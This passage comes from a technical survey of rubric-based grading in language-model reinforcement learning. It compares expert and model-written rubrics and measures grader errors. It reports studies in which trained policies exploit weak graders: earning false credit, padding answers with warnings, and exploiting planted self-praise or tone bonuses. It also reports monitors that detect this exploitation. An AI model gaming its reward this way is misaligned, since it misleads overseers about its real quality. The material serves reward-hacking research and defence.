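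Having the models write more rubrics did not help. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57% however many rubrics it sampled. The model-written rubrics contained only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method. Most of the model-written criteria matched nothing in the human rubric.

One prompt in the benchmark reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". It gives no interest rate, and the human-written rubric requires the response to notice this and ask for one. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so even a grader that applied it perfectly would give a higher score to the worse response, which assumes 3% and calculates a total, than to one that asks for the rate.

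The gap of about 27 points is probably larger than it would be on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why some graders scored below 50% without a rubric.

The physicians' rubrics had no such advantage in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment. A policy trained with them did slightly worse than one trained with rubrics that a model had written from reference answers, whereas the models in *RubricBench* wrote theirs from the prompt alone. A good reference answer can supply the expert knowledge a rubric needs, and may be quicker to write than a list of criteria. Training scores are also less sensitive to differences between rubrics than a test built from misleading pairs.

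*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) instead brings expert judgement into the rubric by selecting criteria that separate the better response from the worse one in difficult pairs. On RubricBench, this reduced the gap to human rubrics from 24.1 points to 0.3, though human rubrics remained better on safety. The method can learn which criteria work only from pairs where the better response is already known.

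Experts do not always write better rubrics than models. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared rubrics for questions about scientific literature in pairs. Human-written rubrics won 28% of their comparisons, ordinary model-written ones 40%, and those from the paper's own method 70%. For medical conversations, however, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models missed the detailed clinical criteria in the human rubrics.

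Models may also be worse than experts at judging how many criteria a task needs. *Rubricon* (2026) gives the average length of rubrics on four professional benchmarks. Rubrics written by experts averaged from 7.4 criteria on one benchmark to 30.5 on another, while those produced by one common way of prompting a model averaged between 19.5 and 22.1 on all four.

### When experts disagree

A rubric can transfer expert judgement to a grader only if the experts agree. In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether a response met a criterion.

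Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the cause of the variation in physicians' verdicts. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of it, the choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Under GRPO, a grader's strictness does no harm if it is the same for every response, because it cancels out, but disagreement about particular responses does not.

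Physicians disagreed in 13.4% of cases where medicine itself is uncertain, about the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous. Clearer prompts might therefore reduce disagreement, although the distinction between these kinds of cases explains only about 3% of its variation.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) found wide disagreement among graders of German law exams, even though these exams seem well suited to a rubric. Students must name the relevant rule, define its elements, apply each one to the facts and state the result. Three graders from a pool of five marked each of 45 solutions blind. They awarded up to 100 points over ten dimensions, with 50 needed to pass. On average, the highest and lowest marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart.

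Six language models marked the same solutions using the rubric and an expert's reference solution. Scores from the main grader, GPT-5.4-mini, differed from the reviewers' mean score by 10.8 points on average, but were neither too high nor too low overall. Nagl and colleagues then tested whether a model could replace a human reviewer. They left out one reviewer at a time and checked whether the model agreed with the others at least as well as that reviewer did. To pass, a model had to do so for at least half of the reviewers.

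On solutions written by people, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each succeeded against three of the five reviewers and passed, while the other four models failed. All six did worse on solutions written by language models, and GPT-5.4-mini succeeded against none of the reviewers. With only five reviewers, one different result would have turned either pass into a failure. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on the human-written solutions is 15% to 95%.

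The passes are therefore weak evidence that a model can replace a reviewer. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with the reviewers' average fell from 0.76 on human-written solutions to 0.64 on model-written ones. This drop is more worrying for training, where the policy writes every response.

### When quality does not divide into items

Experts may agree that one response is better but be unable to explain why in a list of separate criteria. An argument's strength depends on how its parts support one another, and adding up points for each part can miss this.

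In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two models apply 931 expert-written criteria to research reports from three AI systems. The two models disagreed on 14% to 15% of verdicts about depth or about whether a report listed certain things, but on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis. A criterion such as "critically analyses the evidence" still leaves most of the judgement to the grader.

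Adding up points can also hide which requirements are compulsory. One prompt in *RubricBench* asks for a screenplay about a real quarterback from the NFL, the American football league. One response is a screenplay with an invented player. The other names a real player but sets the story in college football and isn't a screenplay. The grader marked both responses as failing the NFL requirement but chose the first because it met four of the five criteria. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an error in applying the rubric, because the rubric required both a screenplay and a real NFL quarterback. They suggest marking such criteria as binding.

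In Gunjal and colleagues' implicit version, the grader weighs the criteria together instead of combining them with a fixed formula. Its better results suggest that a rubric may work better as guidance for an overall judgement than as a list of points to add. But the grader then has to decide how much each criterion matters, which takes more ability and makes the cause of a wrong score harder to find.

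The problem is clearer in tasks that depend on taste. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three Korean language and literature majors scored 6 student essays and 24 model-written ones, using 16 criteria worth 100 points. The model-written essays scored 18.35 points higher on average. Spelling conventions and a suitable level of formality accounted for 44.7% of that difference. All three raters gave every model-written essay full marks for spelling.

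Six student essays are too few to compare students' writing with models', but the result does show how criteria that are easy to measure can dominate a total score. Once every response earns full marks for spelling, a policy in training can learn only from the remaining criteria, which have to describe what makes an essay worth reading.

*R2-Write* (2026) reports more encouraging evidence from creative writing. Three models used rubrics to grade 50 pieces of creative writing and 50 reports, and three human experts then reviewed the scores and the reasons for them. The experts agreed with about 90% of the evaluations. But it is easier to accept a score with a plausible explanation than to arrive at the same score independently. The test also doesn't show whether the rubrics rank the best writing highest. Zhang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no criteria may not capture quality in creative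 writing.

### When the list of faults has no end

A rubric writer can work through a reference answer line by line to find what a good response contains. The reference is little help in predicting faults, because a response can go wrong in an unlimited number of ways, so the writer has to guess which ones will occur.

Models seem to be bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. When Gunjal and colleagues removed every pitfall criterion from their rubrics, the trained policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench, the same as with those criteria included. The researchers suggest that anticipating a model's most common or serious failures takes human intuition and expertise. Alternatively, the policy may rarely have made the listed mistakes, so the criteria seldom applied.

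Some faults are visible only to someone who notices that the request itself has a problem. Another *RubricBench* prompt asks for a program that converts database queries from one language to another and handles "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric requires the response to admit this and state what its program covers. The model-written rubric instead requires particular software libraries and design patterns, and it favours a response that falsely claims to handle everything over an honest one.

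Requests that a model should refuse cause similar trouble. Using their own rubrics, the strongest graders chose the better response in about 25% to 30% of the safety pairs, because the rubrics rewarded helpful content and had no criterion for refusing. Using rubrics written by humans, they chose it in more than 90%. People can therefore anticipate many of the important faults, at least for a fixed set of responses.

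### What a partial rubric can still do

Despite these problems, an incomplete rubric can be useful. The practical alternative is often a grader with no rubric, and that grader also overlooks faults and applies criteria inconsistently.

Zhang and colleagues tested incomplete rubrics by giving graders a random selection of the human criteria. With just two, Gemini 3 Flash chose the better response 75.4% of the time, compared with 56.4% with no rubric and 58.0% with a rubric it generated itself. Using up to eight criteria raised this to 85.3%. GPT-4o-mini reached 64.5% with two human criteria, compared with 40.2% unaided. Two criteria provided most of the improvement, so an expert with little time could still help a lot.

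In training, too, Gunjal and colleagues obtained 34.9% using only the Essential criteria and 37.2% using all of them. In a closely related experiment, they obtained 23.9% with an unguided grader. But four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, worked less well than a separate rubric for each question.

A poor rubric adds much less. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* warns that model-written rubrics may do more harm than having none. All seven graders that Zhang and colleagues compared in *RubricBench* did better overall with self-written rubrics than with no rubric, but most gained less than five points. DeepSeek-V3.2's score on the safety pairs fell slightly, from 33.8% to 31.3%.

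Partial rubrics are riskier in training than in grading a fixed set of responses. If a rubric rewards warnings but not brevity, the policy may learn to add warnings to everything, which can raise its score while making its responses worse.

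## Whether a weak grader holds up during training

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from fixed sets of responses by models that weren't trained against the grader, but training changes the responses. In a hypothetical example, a grader wrongly gives credit for a criterion only when a response has some unusual feature, and 1% of the policy's responses have it. The grader is right 99% of the time before training. With 16 responses per prompt, though, about one group in seven includes a response with the feature, and GRPO makes the feature more likely because it earns extra credit. If training raises the share of responses with the feature to 60%, the same grader is right only 40% of the time.

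A test on fixed responses can therefore make two graders look more alike than they are in training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. GPT-4o-mini reached a macro F1 of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-OSS-120B reached 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as three frontier models. A developer might accept a loss of four to six points for a much cheaper grader, but the two graders differed far more once a policy trained against them.

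### The same policy under two graders

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts. They trained it twice in each field, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the prompts, rubrics and settings the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the policy's responses to 300 test prompts every 25 steps but did not influence training.

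As noted earlier, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts before training were false credits. That is a share of all its verdicts, including the many that rightly gave no credit. False credits make up a much larger share of the credits that the policy learns from. If the untrained policy meets 30% of the criteria, which is close to what the panel found, GPT-4o-mini would give 232 deserved credits and 103 false ones in 1,000 verdicts, so 31% of its credits would be false. The same calculation gives 15% for GPT-OSS-120B.

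To see what training added, the researchers looked only at criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader accepts it at one checkpoint but did not accept it 25 steps earlier. They define the exploitation rate as follows:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

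If ten criteria of equal weight are newly credited and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is meant to be conservative, so a criterion that divides the panel does not count as exploited.

| Field | Training grader | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
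| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, about two thirds of the new credit was for criteria that the whole panel considered unmet. Part of such a rise could occur without exploitation, because once a policy meets the easier criteria, more of the new credits on the harder ones will be mistakes. But the same should happen with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, and there the rate showed no upward trend.

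More capable policies had the same problem. The researchers repeated the medical run, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, using 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the policy. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rates for GPT-OSS-120B are harder to interpret because the model agreed with the human experts about as well as the panel's members did. Some of the credits the panel rejected may therefore have been deserved. The comparison between the two graders is more reliable than either rate alone.

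### How much the weak grader still taught

Training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader improved the policy for a while, even though it gave many false credits. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. In science, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising in both fields, so a developer watching only that reward would have seen no reason to stop training.

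HealthBench provides a separate check, because physicians wrote its rubrics and GPT-4.1, which was neither a training grader nor a panel member, applied them. These are the scores of the two medical policies on the same 1,000 conversations:

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
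| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

Under GPT-4o-mini, the score peaked at step 200. By step 450, the policy had lost 1.5 of the 7.8 points it had gained, or about 19%, although the paper's text gives the loss as 25%. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the score kept rising until step 350 and then levelled off.

At step 200, the policies were only one point apart. A developer who stopped the GPT-4o-mini run there would have gotten about three quarters of the best improvement achieved with the stronger grader. This suggests that a weak grader can be useful for a limited time, if the developer can tell when to stop. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so the exact step could differ in another run.

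### The errors that policies exploit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four main runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the graders' explanations and described in a sentence why the training grader had been wrong. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions.

In 36.0% of cases, the grader gave credit for meeting only some of a criterion's several requirements. In 34.6%, it treated something as stated when the response had at most implied it, or accepted a claim without the reason or qualification the criterion required. In the other 29.4%, it matched too loosely, for instance by accepting a passage on the right topic in place of a specific claim.

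The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly identical and barely changed during training. This suggests that the mistakes come from the difficulty of applying rubrics rather than from GPT-4o-mini in particular. The most common type, at 32.9% of cases, involved a two-part criterion with one part unmet. Rubric writers might avoid some of these errors by splitting such criteria in two, although the study did not test this. Asking the grader about one criterion at a time, instead of the whole rubric, changed its agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

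Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, studied a more extreme error they call vacuous credit, in which a grader marks a criterion as met although the response entirely omits the required information or action. In their example, the rubric requires the response to ask where a patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, and the grader gives full credit.

One experiment tested how much credit depends on the required content, using 1,000 responses that graders had accepted during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each response. It removed everything that satisfied a particular criterion from one copy, and only general statements irrelevant to that criterion from the other. The same graders then judged the copies.

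| Grader | Kept the credit after losing the required content | Kept the credit after losing general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A grader that applied the criteria properly would have withdrawn nearly all the credit in the first column. Some of the original responses may never have contained the required content, in which case the removal took out nothing important and would not change the verdict. Such cases would raise the figures in the first column, but they would also mean that the grader had been giving credit for missing content from the start.

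Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with GPT-4o-mini as the grader in one run and GPT-5.4-mini in another. They checked the trained model with a panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In both runs, the training reward rose while the panel's scores fell. GPT-5.4-mini is much newer than GPT-4o-mini, so the problem is not limited to old graders.

### When a policy finds a fault

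In ordinary training, researchers can't easily tell which of a grader's preferences a policy is exploiting, or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by planting a known fault. Their test environment, CHERRL, gives each response the following reward:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × b

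Here b is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a certain format, a certain tone and praise for the response itself. The environment records the two parts separately, so researchers can see when the total reward rises while the ordinary score stalls or falls.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, with one planted feature in each run. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the feature. They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the two rewards had clearly diverged and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

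They also compared how often each feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. The next table gives this comparison as an odds ratio, where a value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses. The last column gives the trained policy's score on a test of the same kind of task.

| Training data | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step | Final score |
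|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Medical conversations | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Medical conversations | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical conversations | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |

The untrained policy scored 31.7 on instruction following and 42.8 on medical conversations. Training without a planted feature raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4. All six exploited faults therefore reduced or eliminated this improvement, and four left the policy scoring lower than before training.

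On each dataset, the policy exploited a feature earlier if it had been more common in good responses, though three runs per dataset are too few to establish a rule. Ordinary training already makes such a feature more frequent, which gives the policy more chances to earn the grader's bonus. Exploitation sometimes began so late that a 400-step trial would have missed the problem with a grader that favoured self-praise, although this grader later produced the worst results on both datasets.

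The faults were artificial, and a bonus of 0.5 for a single feature is large. Real graders have many weaker biases that are harder to separate. The "ordinary" score also came from a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, so it had errors of its own.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for exploitation in training records. It can see the prompts, rubrics, responses and total rewards, but not which part of the reward is the bonus. The agent compared early and late responses and estimated when exploitation began to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read one step at a time missed three of the six cases. Exploitation occurred in every run compared, so the results don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

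Mahmoud and colleagues propose a different warning sign that needs no outside grader. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt and have it write ten responses to each of 300 test prompts. Then they calculate how probable the policy finds each of those responses with and without the rubric in front of it. The difference is the self-internalization gap:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

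The gap is normally negative, because these responses are more probable when the policy is given the rubric that prompted them. As the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric, the gap moves towards zero. If the gap stops closing, the policy has probably stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, even if its reward is still rising.

In the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training, around when the panel's score peaked. In tests with three sizes of policy, the checkpoint chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13 points below the best one on the panel's 0-to-100 scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points below for the checkpoint chosen by training reward.

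In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained medical policy a score of 0.25, which rose to 0.75 when the policy's prompt included the rubric criteria. The best checkpoint trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader reached only 0.38. The policy could already do much of what the rubrics rewarded, so training had to teach it, in part, which things to include.

### A better grader with an incomplete rubric

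A stronger grader greatly reduces false credit, but it can't correct a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical policy trained by GPT-OSS-120B. The three panel models compared its responses with those of the untrained policy. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them.

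The panel also rated both policies from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained policy's responses had become more complete and worse in every other respect. Their average length had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

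The researchers trace this to what the rubrics reward. A response meets a presence-based criterion by including something, such as a fact, a warning or a recommended style, and an absence-based criterion by avoiding something, such as a false statement. Among 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts, presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. A language model sorted the criteria and could not place those that carried the remaining 1.1%.

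During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in criteria that require safety warnings, which a policy can easily meet by adding standard advice to every response.

A longer response can often earn more points under such a rubric. An added sentence may meet another criterion, and usually no criterion deducts points if the sentence is false or irrelevant. In the study's data, among responses to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer and contain more claims. They also contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria a response met. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said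 more.

These are correlations, and the study did not test whether training a policy on rebalanced rubrics would remove the problem. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing pitfall criteria left their policy's HealthBench score unchanged. But presence-based criteria make up 76.1% of HealthBench's weight, so the score may have missed much of what the pitfall criteria prevented.

The instructions for judging without a rubric also affected the result. They included conciseness and relevance as qualities to rate, and required graders to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Graders with different instructions might have penalized the longer responses less. No people took part in this comparison, so it doesn't show which responses patients or doctors would prefer. Still, all three models' ratings showed a fall in factual correctness, which is hard to dismiss as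 a matter of taste.

The disagreement was milder on HealthBench's own conversations. The policy's score under the physicians' rubrics rose by about ten points, while its overall rating without rubrics fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The average length of its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The HealthBench gains reported above are therefore good evidence that the policy met more of the physicians' criteria, but weaker evidence that its answers were better overall.

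Ratings still fell less with a stronger grader. In medicine, training with GPT-4o-mini lowered the rubric-free overall rating by 2.26 points, compared with 0.95 for GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points. The science policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B came closest to matching its untrained version, but it won only 37.6% of comparisons against it.

### A small grader that trained a good policy

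In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) obtained a good result with a grader much smaller than any of those above. The grader is based on Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and never writes out a verdict.

The language model reads a question, a response and one criterion. A simple classifier, called a probe, then uses the model's internal representation of this text to estimate the probability that the response meets the criterion. Training the probe took 3,766 verdicts from GPT-4o, which cost about $2.43, and left the language model unchanged.

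On a fixed set of science responses, Qwen3-1.7B's written verdicts had a macro F1 of 0.443 against GPT-4o's verdicts, while a probe on the same model reached 0.835. The small model apparently represents much of the information needed to judge a criterion but can't reliably express it. When the researchers doubled the test set by adding responses from two other families of models, the probe's score on the whole set fell to 0.741. Training the policy also changes the responses a grader judges, so a similar drop could occur during training.

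Xie and colleagues then used GRPO to train the same policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, separately with each of several graders. GPT-4o scored each trained policy on 100 test prompts. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

| Training grader | Macro F1 on fixed responses | Reward near the end of training | Final score from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | Not reported | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.911 | 0.643 |
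| 4B probe | 0.851 | Not reported | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.506 |
| 8B model, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.706 | 0.594 |

The 1.7B probe trained the policy with the highest score and needed 2.3 hours of grading time, compared with 25 hours for the 8B model's written verdicts. But with only 100 test prompts, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.573 to 0.708 for the 1.7B probe and from 0.523 to 0.662 for the 8B model. The small grader may therefore not have trained the better policy, though its saving in grading time is much clearer.

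GPT-4o also supplied the verdicts used to train the probe. If GPT-4o wrongly accepts certain responses, the probe may learn to accept them too, and a policy that exploits this will still score well in the final test. The test therefore measures how well the probe can replace GPT-4o, but doesn't provide the separate check that a reference panel would.

Other evidence suggests that the policy did improve. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which has fixed answers, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, human annotators preferred the trained policy in 72 and the untrained one in 6, with the rest tied or undecided. The annotators belonged to the research team and could see the reference answers and the titles of the criteria. They also compared the trained policy only with the untrained one, so their judgments don't show whether the 1.7B probe is a better training grader than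 the 8B model. On a set of fixed responses, GPT-5 agreed with GPT-4o on about 85% of criteria, but those responses didn't come from a policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o's errors.

Before training, the 8B probe agreed best with GPT-4o on fixed responses, but it then trained the worst of the five policies. Late in training, it gave almost every sampled response a perfect reward. The rewards for four responses to the same prompt had an average standard deviation of only 0.0005. The GRPO formula given earlier divides by the standard deviation, which turns even such tiny differences into full-sized advantages, so the policy may have been learning from noise.

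The 1.7B probe also seems to have come to score responses too highly. It gave an average reward of 0.911 late in training, while GPT-4o gave the resulting policy 0.643. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two figures come from different prompts and the first covers only 32 responses, but the gap is in the direction Mahmoud and colleagues would predict.

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. In both, a policy improved under a weak grader. Xie and colleagues began with a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so it had easy improvements to make. On one question about gas pressures, the base model only repeated definitions, while the trained policy solved the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues began with a model that could already follow instructions, and kept training it after it stopped improving. Xie and colleagues report final scores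 at only one training step, so we can't tell whether their policy was still improving or had already passed its best.

A grader's size is also a poor guide to whether it is weak at this particular job. The probe learned from verdicts on the same kind of rubric it would apply during policy training, while GPT-4o-mini in the other study relied on a general prompt. Having a reference panel judge several checkpoints from the probe's run would show whether a small specialised grader holds up better.

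### Making false credit harder to earn

Stopping early limits the damage from a weak grader but gives up any further improvement. Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, instead changes how the grader awards credit. The grader gives three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether there is evidence to support it. The criterion earns the lowest of the three. For example, a response that states the wrong sample size for a study has the required content but doesn't satisfy the criterion. The grader also scores the whole response for unsupported claims, and this score limits the total reward. The limit addresses some of the errors that presence-based rubrics miss.

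MetaRubric also pairs each prompt with a version in which one important fact is different, such as the patient's age. Each version has its own rubric, so the same general answer is less likely to earn full credit on both. For most tasks, a separate small model tries to answer multiple-choice questions using only the policy's response. The policy earns extra reward if its response contains the information needed to answer them. The method also adjusts the criteria during training.

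Fan and Yoon compared the method with ordinary GRPO and three variants of it. These are the results on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers of yes, no or maybe:

| Policy | Ordinary GRPO | Best of the three variants | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

On PubMedQA, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 points but the best GRPO variant by only 0.2 to 1.8. The test has 500 questions, so 0.2 points is one question, and each result comes from one training run. Removing only the evidence checks lowered Qwen3-4B's score on the harder part of HealthBench by 1.22 points. The checks probably help, but most of the large improvement on PubMedQA could come from choosing a better training algorithm.

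Fan and Yoon mention two other remedies. Rubric dropout leaves out randomly chosen criteria during training, so the policy can't get false credit every time from a criterion the grader misjudges. RLR3 uses fixed rules to check what it can and restricts what the grader sees. A grader that sees less of the response has fewer chances to be swayed by material irrelevant to the criterion, but it could also miss a contradiction elsewhere in the response.

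Policies scored highly when their prompt included the rubric, which suggests a way to train them without a grader. A developer could show the policy the rubric, collect its responses, and train it to give similar responses without the rubric. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output, produced with extra information. The policy would have no grader to mislead, and the untrained medical policy scored 0.75 with the rubric, so its responses could be useful examples. But if the rubric mostly rewards adding material, a policy that follows it closely may still learn to write long answers with more mistakes.

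## Whether grading material goes out of date

Grading material that is correct when training begins can stop working later. This can happen in four ways, and each needs its own remedy.

| What changes | What a developer would see | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The policy meets every criterion | Rewards near the maximum, with little difference between responses | Harder criteria or harder prompts |
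| The policy develops behaviour the authors did not foresee | Reward rises while an outside check stalls or falls | Criteria written after reading the new responses |
| The answers leak into training data | High scores on old questions but not on new ones | New questions |
| The facts change | Up-to-date answers lose reward | Corrected references |

New grading criteria help little once an answer has leaked, because the policy has already memorized it, as GPT-5.2 had memorized some of the SWE-bench fixes. The reward can't show whether the policy recalled the answer or worked it out.

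Most research on renewing grading material deals with two problems that are easy to confuse: rubrics the policy has exhausted and behaviour the rubric did not foresee. In the medical run where responses grew longer and less accurate, the trained policy still met only 42.5% of the presence-based criteria, so it had not exhausted them. Harder criteria of the same kind would probably have made the responses even longer.

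### A nearly exhausted rubric

If a policy writes eight responses to a prompt and all of them score 0.9, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This wastes computing time but does no other harm.

Now suppose the missing 0.1 belongs to a criterion that none of the responses meets, and the grader wrongly gives one response credit for it. That response scores 1.0:

mean = (7 × 0.9 + 1.0) / 8 = 0.9125

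standard deviation = 0.033

advantage = (1.0 − 0.9125) / 0.033 ≈ 2.6

The other seven responses each get an advantage of about −0.4. The criterion's weight doesn't affect the advantages. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the standard deviation would shrink in proportion and the highest advantage would still be about 2.6.

The same mistake matters much less when the responses really differ. If the eight scores run evenly from 0.2 to 0.9, a false credit that lifts one response from 0.5 to 0.6 changes its advantage from −0.22 to 0.16. A nearly exhausted rubric therefore magnifies the effect of the grader's errors. If the grader gives false credit for the last criterion 5% of the time, about a third of groups will contain at least one error, and the policy will have nothing else to learn from in those groups. This may explain what went wrong with the 8B probe in the previous section.

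Not dividing by the standard deviation would reduce the advantage in the example from 2.6 to 0.09. A developer could also skip prompts on which the scores barely differ.

Deleting the criteria that every response meets does not help by itself, because each one adds the same amount to all eight scores and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the mean. To give the policy something to learn, a developer needs new criteria that separate better responses from worse ones.

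### Finding new criteria by comparing responses

Rezaei and colleagues add criteria during training with a method called OnlineRubrics. It starts from a rubric that people have written and repeats these steps for each prompt:

1. The current policy writes eight responses, and an earlier version of it writes eight more. The earlier version is either the untrained policy or the one from the previous step.
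2. The language model o3-mini compares the responses in eight pairs. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria.
3. A second prompt merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the responses on the human and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The new criteria apply to a single update. When the prompt comes up again, o3-mini starts afresh from the human rubric.

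Under its instructions, o3-mini must base each criterion on something in the responses, not on its own knowledge. One resulting criterion is that a response should avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", which could counteract the padding that presence-based criteria encourage. But if both responses in a pair make the same mistake, o3-mini can't detect it by comparing them.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,500 general prompts and, separately, on 1,864 expert prompts in science and mathematics. They tested the policies on other prompts from the same collections, using only human-written criteria. They also tested them on Arena-Hard and two versions of AlpacaEval, one of which corrects for response length.

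| Criteria used in training | General test | Expert test | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human rubric | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human rubric and fixed general criteria | 59.4 | 39.7 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human rubric and criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
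| Human rubric and criteria from pairs (previous step) | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

In the fourth row, the most informative comparison, o3-mini read one response at a time from the untrained policy, so the criteria could not reflect anything the policy learned later. They still produced 1.9 of the 2.2 points that OnlineRubrics gained over the human rubric on the general test, and 1.7 of the 2.3 points on the expert test. On these tests, most of the benefit seems to come from having more criteria rather than from updating them as the policy changes.

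Comparing pairs helped much more on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but the gain over the human rubric on AlpacaEval falls from 8.6 points to 2.4 after correcting for length, so longer responses probably explain much of it. These scores also measure general quality, not how often the policy praised its own answers, the unforeseen behaviour that Rezaei and colleagues gave as a reason for renewing rubrics.

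### Keeping the criteria that still separate responses

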